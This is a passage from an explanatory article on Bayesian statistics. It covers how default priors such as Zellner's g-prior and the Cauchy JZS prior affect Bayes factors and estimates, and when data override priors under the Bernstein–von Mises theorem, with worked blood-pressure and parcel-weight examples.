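In a regression, the equivalent prior is Arnold Zellner's g-prior. It gives the coefficients a joint normal prior whose covariance is a multiple of the covariance of their estimates from the data. The prior therefore allows for correlations between predictors, and it rescales with the coefficient if an analyst records a predictor in kilograms instead of grams. With g defined relative to one observation, as above, g = 1 again gives the prior as much information as one observation. Zellner defined g relative to the whole sample, so the same prior has g = n in his notation.

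For a yes-or-no outcome, one trial at a probability of 50% carries information of ¼, so the unit-information value is g = 4. Hanson, Branscum and Johnson (2014) show in *Informative g-Priors for Logistic Regression* that an analyst can approximate a prior with a given g by adding 4/g imaginary trials to the data, half of them successes, so g = 4 adds one trial.

They also show that the prior variance of a typical case's logit is g times the number of coefficients, so weak priors accumulate here too. With 100 coefficients and g = 4, the prior puts 80% of predicted probabilities below 0.7% or above 99.3%, although the whole prior carries only as much information as one trial. Like Newman and colleagues, Hanson and colleagues avoid this by making the predicted probability roughly uniform, which here requires a prior equivalent to about 122 imaginary trials.

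The accumulation also affects tests, because each extra coefficient multiplies the Bayes factor for the null by another √(1 + ng). Suppose ten unrelated predictors each have z = 1.96 in a sample of 100. A joint test of all ten gives a p-value of about 0.00003. With g = 1, each predictor has a Bayes factor of 1.5 for the null, so the joint Bayes factor is 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1 in favour of no effects.

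*Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* (Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that includes √n once per test instead of once per coefficient, which amounts to a narrower prior on each coefficient. For the same ten predictors, this formula gives 120 to 1 in favour of an effect. The two "default" priors lead to opposite and apparently decisive conclusions. The second conclusion is easier to believe, because a narrower prior would predict ten effects that are all 0.2 standard deviations in size.

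### The Cauchy default in psychology

When σ is unknown, a normal prior with a fixed g limits how large the Bayes factor in favor of an effect can be at a given sample size. With g = 1 and three observations, it can never exceed 4 to 1, even if all three patients' blood pressure falls by exactly 50 points, which looks like overwhelming evidence of an effect. The normal prior gives so little probability to effects many times larger than σ that the alternative also predicts such data badly.

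Jeffreys avoided this by using a Cauchy prior for the effect measured in standard deviations. In 1980 Zellner and Aloysius Siow extended the idea to regression. Their prior is a g-prior in which g has its own distribution, which allows very large values. Psychologists call this the JZS prior, after Jeffreys, Zellner and Siow. The widely used program JASP and R package BayesFactor include it in their Bayesian t-tests.

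In large samples, the Cauchy prior favours the null slightly more than a normal prior of the same scale, by a factor of 1.25 when the estimate is close to zero, because the Cauchy has less density there. The current default scale for the Cauchy prior is √2/2, or about 0.71 standard deviations. This puts half of the prior probability on effects larger than 0.71 in either direction, while psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one. For the blood pressure study, the default prior gives about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the null.

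### How arbitrary the width is

No mathematical result singles out a prior worth one observation, or a Cauchy scale of 0.71, as the right choice. *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* (Lovric, 2025) proves that for any significant result in the normal case, the Bayes factor favours an effect if the prior is narrow enough and the null if it is wide enough. With 50 observations and z = 2, the Bayes factor for the null is 0.83 with a prior standard deviation of 0.8σ, 1.47 with 1.5σ, and 1.00 with the default Cauchy scale.

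Lovric calls this more troubling than ordinary sensitivity to the prior, because the direction of the evidence changes. But 0.83 and 1.47 are both close to 1, and an analyst who gets either should conclude that the data provide little evidence either way. Reversing a stronger result takes a much wider prior. With 50 observations, the evidence changes direction at a prior standard deviation of 0.9σ for z = 1.96, 3.2σ for z = 2.5 and 12.7σ for z = 3. Few analysts would defend a prior under which effects of 12 standard deviations are typical.

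The arbitrary choice of prior width matters more in large studies with small effects. With 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, Lovric finds that the Bayes factor for the null rises from 0.62 to 20.7 as the prior standard deviation increases from 0.05σ to 2σ. But the two extremes compare the null with effects of different sizes. The observed average is 0.028σ, which is compatible with effects around 0.05σ but is poor evidence for effects around 2σ.

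A p-value of 0.05 is not strong evidence of an effect, whatever the width of the prior. In the blood pressure study, the Bayes factor for an effect is at most 2.1 to 1 under a normal prior centred on zero, and it reaches that value when the prior's standard deviation is 1.7 points. Aust and colleagues cite an upper bound of 2.46 to 1 for a wide class of priors.

Several recent papers suggest reporting the Bayes factor for a range of prior widths. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) plots it as a function of the prior's scale. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) computes the whole curve from one extended model, and in its t-test example the data favour the null at every Cauchy scale up to 2. Gallistel's *The Importance of Proving the Null* proposes a criterion for such curves. If the odds on the null approach 1 from above as the largest effect considered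 shrinks to zero, the data favour the null over any vaguer alternative. In the normal model, this happens whenever z is less than 1.

### Favouring the null too readily

When a prior puts most of its weight on large effects, the test can favor no effect even though a small one exists. The table shows how often a study of 100 patients would reach odds of 3 to 1 for or against an effect, calculated with the formula for the normal case. The first prior is the unit-information prior, and the second matches the size of the real effect.

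| Prior standard deviation | True effect | 3 to 1 or more for an effect | Neither | 3 to 1 or more for the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 1% | 11% | 88% |
| 10 points | 2 points | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| 2 points | 0 | 3% | 97% | none |
| 2 points | 2 points | 43% | 57% | none |

If the drug changes blood pressure by 2 points, a third of studies analyzed with the unit-information prior would give a Bayes factor of 3 or more for the null. With the matched prior and 100 patients, that Bayes factor can't exceed 2.2, even when the null is true. The choice of prior width therefore determines whether the analyst risks supporting a false null or failing to support a true one.

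Bartlett suggested narrowing the prior as the sample grows, since researchers who expect small effects plan large studies. Wagenmakers and Ly object that large samples often have other causes, such as cheap online surveys. Also, no amount of data can strongly support the null under a prior that narrows in this way. If ng stays at 1, for example, the Bayes factor for the null never exceeds about 1.4.

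A better reply is to set the prior's width from knowledge of the subject, before seeing the data. A company testing a blood pressure drug, for example, usually knows from similar drugs whether to expect an effect of 2 points or 10. *Informed Bayesian t Tests* describes a flexible prior that includes the Cauchy default as a special case, and illustrates it with a prior based on expert judgement. For cases without such knowledge, *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection* (Berger and Pericchi, 2001) compares four default methods, including the BIC, conventional priors and the intrinsic Bayes factor. The intrinsic Bayes factor uses a minimal part of the data to turn an improper prior into a proper one. For a normal mean with known σ, that part is one observation.

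Velidi and colleagues applied their default to 71,126 results from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Of the 30,790 results with a p-value of 0.05 or less, 4,088 had a Bayes factor that favoured the null. They treat these as candidate false positives, but many are probably small real effects. The 40,336 non-significant results imply at most about 42,500 true nulls, which would produce only about 2,100 false positives at the 5% level. The remaining 2,000 or so would need another explanation, such as companies leaving unsuccessful analyses out of the registry.

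### Whether any effect is exactly zero

Many statisticians doubt that a point null is ever true, since almost any drug or lesson must have some small effect. Cousins (2013) argues in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* that particle physicists, by contrast, often believe that a null, such as the absence of a new force, holds far more precisely than they can measure. The paradox therefore matters in practice in physics, where the possible strengths of a new force can span a range much wider than the measurement error.

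Outside physics, the null can mean that an effect is negligible. Wagenmakers and Ly show that the paradox doesn't require an exact zero, only a null whose prior is more concentrated around zero than the alternative's. If the null allows effects with a standard deviation of 0.1 points of blood pressure, which is too small to matter clinically, the Bayes factor for the 100 patients barely changes, from 1.50 to 1.52.

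In very large samples, testing for an exactly zero effect and testing for a negligible one can give different answers. If a million patients show an average fall of 0.05 points and z = 5, the data favour an effect over an exact zero by 268 to 1. The same data favour a negligible effect over the unit-information alternative by 88 to 1. Both results are correct, but a doctor would want to know whether the effect is negligible.

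*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that replacing the point null with an interval lets the analyst use one prior for both hypotheses, even an improper one. With a flat prior, the data from the million patients make it practically certain that the effect is within 0.1 points of zero. With 100 patients, the interval test is biased in the opposite direction from the point-null test. Even if the observed average change were exactly zero, the interval would have a probability of only 8%, because the standard error is ten times the largest effect that counts as negligible.

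## When evidence overrides a prior and when it cannot

Blood pressure data from a million patients outweigh any reasonable prior on the size of a drug's effect, but after ten operations without a death, the estimated risk of death depends largely on the prior. The table compares the eight problems covered so far. "Weight" is the number of observations that a typical prior for the problem is worth.

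| Problem | Absurd answer avoided | Weight | When data override the prior | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event never seen | A probability of exactly zero | 1 or 2 trials | After about 1/p trials, if the true probability is p | One imaginary event outweighs a thousand real trials |
| Average and spread from two readings | A scale with no error at all | 0 or 1 reading | After about ten readings | A guess at the scatter that is far too large still doubles the interval |
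| Lifetime from age | No time left | No completed lifetimes | After about ten completed lifetimes | The prior ignores a known time scale, such as a human lifespan |
| Perfect separation | An infinite effect | About 1 trial per coefficient | Not while the separation lasts, for the upper limit of the effect | The prior sets the size of the effect |
| Few groups | A spread of exactly zero | About 1 group | With five or more groups, however many people each contains | A "vague" prior forces the spread towards zero |
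| Earlier placebo patients | A placebo rate judged from six patients | 43 patients | After a similar number of new patients | A useless drug looks effective |
| Many unknowns | Nearly every prediction close to 0% or 100% | 1 per unknown | When observations far outnumber unknowns | Priors that look harmless one by one are strong together |
| Testing for zero effect | Certainty that there is no effect | 1 observation | Quickly for the estimate, slowly for the test | A small real effect looks like none |

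Maximum likelihood gives an absurd answer for the Berlin Wall. A visit at a random moment is most likely to find the Wall at age eight if it lasts exactly eight years, so the maximum likelihood estimate of its remaining life is zero. The placebo patients are the only case where the analyst wants a strong prior, and where the data alone give a poor estimate rather than an absurd one.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

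The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains mathematically why data override priors. With enough data, the posterior comes close to a normal curve centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. The width of that curve depends on the information in the data and not on the prior, so two analysts with different priors end up with practically the same posterior. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, notes that the theorem also justifies Bayesian intervals in classical terms, because a 95% posterior interval then contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

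*The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives a modern version with these conditions:

- The observations are independent and come from a smooth model with a fixed number of unknowns.
- The data carry information about every unknown.
- The true value does not lie at the edge of the possible range.
- The prior density is positive and continuous at the true value.
- The posterior concentrates around the true value as data accumulate.

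The theorem holds because a smooth prior is nearly constant over a short enough interval. Near 150 grams, the density of the parcel's original prior falls by about 2% per gram. After 100 readings the standard error is 5 grams, so the density changes by about 10% across one standard error, and the prior moves the estimate by 10% of a standard error. After 10,000 readings the standard error is half a gram, and both percentages drop to 1%. The shift caused by the prior shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

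The theorem gives no sample size at which this becomes true for a particular problem. The survey of 3,000 people about attractive parents and daughters was far too small, because measuring a difference of half a percentage point to within a quarter of a point would take about half a million respondents. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt add that people with more data ask more detailed questions, so in practice the prior rarely becomes irrelevant. Once a survey is large enough to estimate the national average well, for example, researchers soon use it to estimate averages for small groups within each region.

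The condition that the true value not lie at the edge of its possible range matters for several of the eight problems. If eight coaching programmes are equally good, the true spread between them is zero, and the posterior can't become a full normal curve because a spread can't be negative. A risk of one in a million lies inside the range but so close to zero that the normal approximation is poor until the event has happened dozens of times.

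### Cromwell's rule

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a value with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the data. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against prior probabilities of 0 or 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested giving even the idea that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of one in a million, so that astronauts returning with cheese could change one's mind.

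Evidence can overcome a very small prior probability but not a prior probability of zero. Suppose someone thinks a coin is almost certainly fair but gives a one-in-a-million probability to it having two heads, and then sees only heads. Each toss doubles the odds that the coin has two heads, so the odds are about even after 20 heads and about 1,000 to 1 after 30. Someone who began at zero would still be certain after a million heads that the coin had a tail.

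With continuous quantities, analysts usually break the rule by setting a hard limit. Suppose the prior for the parcel's weight is flat from 0 to 120 grams and zero above that, but 100 readings average 150 grams. The 95% interval then runs from 117.7 to 120 grams. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, studies this situation for a wide class of models. The posterior concentrates on the permitted value whose predictions are closest to the real distribution of the data, here 120 grams.

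The false certainty also grows faster than justified certainty would. After 100 readings, the interval is 2.3 grams wide with the limit and would be about 20 grams wide without it. A hundred times more data would make the interval nearly a hundred times narrower with the limit, but only ten times narrower without it. By contrast, the very strong normal prior, equivalent to 50 readings, only delays the right answer, and its estimate after 10,000 readings is 149.8 grams.

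A hard limit can safely exclude impossible values, such as a negative weight. For values that are merely implausible, a thin tail has nearly the same effect when there is little data, and it still allows a correction later. The 800-year limit on the Berlin Wall's lifetime was convenient for calculating an average, but an analyst who took it literally would have no posterior for a wall that reached its 801st year.

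### Quantities the data never inform

Some quantities stay uncertain because the data carry no information about them. Suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a question, and half of those say yes. The share of yes in the whole population could then be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how the other 20% would answer. With a flat prior on the share among non-respondents, the 95% interval for the population runs from 40.5% to 59.5%. An analyst who expects non-respondents to resemble respondents, and gives their share a Beta(50, 50) prior, gets an interval from about 48% to 52%. Surveying ten million more people at the same response rate would not narrow either interval.

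A quantity is partially identified when even unlimited data can only narrow it to a range of values. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, proves that in many such problems the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the region the data allow. For example, if an instrument drops the decimals, the average of its readings places the true average within a range one unit wide, and the prior determines how the posterior is spread over that range. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) likewise finds that the data eventually reveal the correct region, but the shape of the posterior inside it still depends on the prior.

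A prior's lasting influence is harder to notice when the data determine only a combination of two quantities. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt use the example of a Gaussian process, a common model for a curve that varies randomly. One setting controls how far the curve strays from its average, and another controls how quickly it changes. However densely the same stretch of curve is observed, the data determine only a product of the two, so a slow curve with large swings looks the same as a fast one with small swings. A prior that discourages fast curves therefore also discourages small swings, which the analyst may not have intended. Because the data can't distinguish between these combinations, the analyst has to choose a prior that weighs them sensibly.

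### Unknowns that multiply with the data

The theorem assumes a fixed number of unknowns, but often each new observation adds another unknown, as with the hospitals that were each measured once. The normal(0, 1) prior keeps half the weight in each hospital's estimate whether there are ten hospitals or ten thousand, unless the analyst uses the hospitals' data to estimate the prior's width.

In other models, the number of unknowns grows, but more slowly than the data. Katsevich shows that for regression models of the logistic type, the theorem still holds if the number of observations is much larger than the square of the number of unknowns, up to a factor that depends on the model. Earlier proofs required it to be much larger than the cube. For 100 coefficients, the requirement falls from far more than a million observations to far more than 10,000.

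These conditions guarantee that the theorem holds, but a factor that depends on the model can make them much stricter. *Finite Sample Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems* (Panov, 2013) gives an example in which the theorem fails once the number of unknowns approaches the cube root of the sample size, which is about 22 for 10,000 observations. For the probabilities of 50,000 words, Katsevich's condition requires more than 100 trillion words of text, because many of the 50,000 must be extremely rare. That figure applies to the joint posterior of all the words. For the single word "the", the flat prior's 50,000 imaginary observations fall to 1% of the total after five million words of text.

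When a model has infinitely many unknowns, the posterior's credible intervals need not contain the true value as often as they should, even if the posterior converges to the truth (*Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method*, 2026).

### What counts as one observation

A prior worth "one observation" can be very weak or very strong, because an observation can be one patient or a whole study. In his blog post *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019), Gelman considers an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 1. Under a flat prior, the true value has an 84% chance of being positive, equivalent to offering 5-to-1 odds on a result that could easily be noise. When a reader asked who would judge the sign of the true value from one observation, Gelman answered that the estimate of 1 came from a whole experiment.

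The blood pressure trial, with 100 patients and a standard error of 1 point, shows how much the distinction matters. The table gives results for average falls of 1 point and 5 points.

| Prior on the true fall | Worth | Chance of a real fall, if the average is 1 | Estimate, if the average is 1 | Estimate, if the average is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | nothing | 84% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | one patient | 84% | 0.99 | 4.95 |
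| Normal, standard deviation 1 | one study, or 100 patients | 76% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | about half a study | 76% | 0.55 | 4.6 |

The prior worth one patient changes almost nothing. For the weak result, the prior worth one study reduces the odds from about 5:1 to about 3:1. But it also halves the estimated effect when the observed average fall is 5 points, even though such a fall is overwhelming evidence of an effect. The resulting 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 3.9 points and excludes the observed average. The Cauchy prior has the same effect on the weak result but hardly any on the strong one because of its heavy tails, as explained earlier.

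Van Zwet (2018), in *A default prior for regression coefficients*, proposed the normal prior with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. He starts from the known result that, among priors that have a single peak and are symmetric about zero, the flat prior gives the highest probability that the estimate has the right sign. The 84% is therefore an upper limit, and anyone who thinks small effects are more likely than large ones should assign a lower probability. A 2015 post on Gelman's blog presents the same point as a paradox, in that adding prior information tends to weaken conclusions. Van Zwet warns against using his own prior when the p-value is below 0.001, since such results would occur only 2% of the time under that prior.

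Some readers defended the 5-to-1 bet. One gave the example of using a micrometer to measure an object whose length we can judge by eye only to within thousands of the micrometer's standard errors. If the reading is one standard error above an inch, the odds are indeed 5 to 1 that the object is longer than an inch. Gelman replied that a prior that wide assumes large values are common, and that this is rarely true of the effects researchers study. Both are right about their own case, because the odds depend on how widely true values vary compared with the standard error.

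### Priors scaled by the standard error

Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, suggest measuring that range from a large collection of similar studies. They divide each estimate by its standard error to get a z-value. A z-value is the true effect in standard errors plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so they fit a mixture of normal curves to the z-values and subtract 1 from each curve's variance. The result is the distribution of true effects in that field, in standard errors. The analyst multiplies it by the new study's standard error to get a prior.

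From 86 replications of psychology experiments, van Zwet and Gelman found that an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero should shrink by a factor of 1.7 and has the wrong sign 9% of the time. For 178 late-stage drug trials, the factor was 1.15 and the chance of a wrong sign was 3%. *Default informative priors for effect sizes* (van Zwet, 2021) repeats the analysis with more than 20,000 results from the Cochrane database of medical trials. In that collection, an estimate two standard errors from zero shrinks to 1.24 standard errors, and half of the studies overestimate the effect by at least 23%. Where no suitable collection of past results exists, van Zwet and Gelman suggest the Cauchy prior from the last row of the table, which resembles the Cochrane results.

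A prior scaled to the standard error narrows as the sample grows, so the Bernstein–von Mises theorem no longer applies. Suppose the observed average fall in blood pressure stays at 2 points. With a normal prior as wide as the standard error, the estimate is 1 point after both 100 and 10,000 patients. With a Cauchy prior of the same scale, it rises from 1.3 to 1.99. Van Zwet and Gelman cite a proof that t priors scaled this way, including the Cauchy, always lose their influence as the sample grows unless the true effect is exactly zero.

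They also concede that the method violates Bayes' theorem when data arrive in stages. In the normal version, if 400 patients show an average fall of 2 points, analysing them all together gives an estimate of 1 point. Analysing the first 100 and then updating with the other 300 gives 1.6, because the prior keeps the width it had for the first 100. They argue in defence that any default prior for a continuous quantity involves some incoherence, and that researchers already judge results by how many standard errors they are from zero.

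In the comments on van Zwet's post, Greenland objected that a Cauchy prior with scale 1 on a logistic regression coefficient allows odds ratios up to about 330,000 within its central 95%. Setting the prior's scale to the standard error helps larger studies, since a standard error of 0.3 lowers that limit to about 45. But a small study has a large standard error, so it gets a wide prior that its data are least able to correct. Another commenter preferred having no default, because most users never change one. Van Zwet answered that the flat prior is already the default nearly everywhere and is about the worst choice.

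### Weak compared with what

Van Zwet and Gelman's priors can be narrow even when they draw on very general information, so width alone does not show how much a prior contributes. Michael Evans and Gun Ho Jang, in *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another*, instead compare two priors. The base prior describes the analyst's actual beliefs. A second prior is weakly informative relative to it if, for data the base prior predicts, the second prior would produce prior-data conflict no more often than the base prior does.

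To apply the definition, the analyst sets a threshold for conflict, such as data so improbable that the prior gives only a 5% chance of anything at least as improbable. If the base prior is right, data will conflict with it 5% of the time. If, under the same assumption, data conflict with the second prior only 2.5% of the time, Evans and Jang call the second prior 50% less informative. For normal priors with the same centre, a wider prior is always weakly informative relative to a narrower one. With plenty of readings, widening the parcel's prior from 50 to 57 grams halves the conflicts. The same change reduces the prior's weight, counted in observations, only from 1 reading to about 0.76, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

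For success rates, a wider prior can be more informative than a narrower one. Suppose an analyst's real beliefs are Beta(2, 2) and the data will be 20 trials. By the 5% threshold, about 2% of the samples the analyst expects would conflict with this prior. A Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior has nearly five times the variance and counts as only a fiftieth of a trial, but 98% of those samples would conflict with it. It assigns a 97% chance to all 20 trials having the same outcome, which the analyst doesn't believe.

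The definition does not cover whether the base prior is any good, and Evans and Jang offer no way to choose between, for example, a normal and a t prior that are equally weak by their measure.

### Checking how much a prior matters

The simplest check is to divide the posterior standard deviation of each quantity by its prior standard deviation. With a normal prior and normal data, the square of this ratio equals the weight of the prior mean in the posterior mean. A ratio of 0.1 means the prior has a weight of 1%, and a ratio close to 1 means the data have added almost nothing.

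| Analysis | Ratio | Prior's apparent share |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel, one reading | 0.71 | 50% |
| Parcel, 100 readings | 0.10 | 1% |
| Attractive parents, weakly informative prior | 0.99 | 98% |
| Yes answers among people who didn't respond | 1.00 | 100% |
| No deaths in 10 operations, flat prior | 0.27 | 7% |
| No events in 1,000 trials, flat prior | 0.003 | 0.001% |

The last row shows how the check can fail. If the true probability is one in a million, the flat prior's estimate is a thousand times too high, yet the ratio is small enough to suggest that the prior hardly matters. A very wide prior always produces a small ratio, whatever its effect on the estimate. A Cauchy prior has no standard deviation, but the check can use the width of its middle 50% instead.

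The analyst should therefore also refit the model with other priors, such as one half as wide, one twice as wide, one with heavier tails, and one that a critic of the result would choose. For the 1,000 trials without an event, the estimates run from about 1 in 1,000 with the flat prior to 1 in 100,000 with Beta(0.01, 9.99). This spread reasonably reflects how little the data determine the estimate. If the conclusion holds under all the reasonable alternatives, the choice among them doesn't matter. Otherwise, the report should include the range of results.

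In models with many unknowns, the analyst should apply both checks to totals and predictions as well as to single coefficients. A test of whether an effect is exactly zero needs a separate comparison, because a wider prior can greatly change the Bayes factor while leaving the posterior almost unchanged, as in the blood pressure trial.
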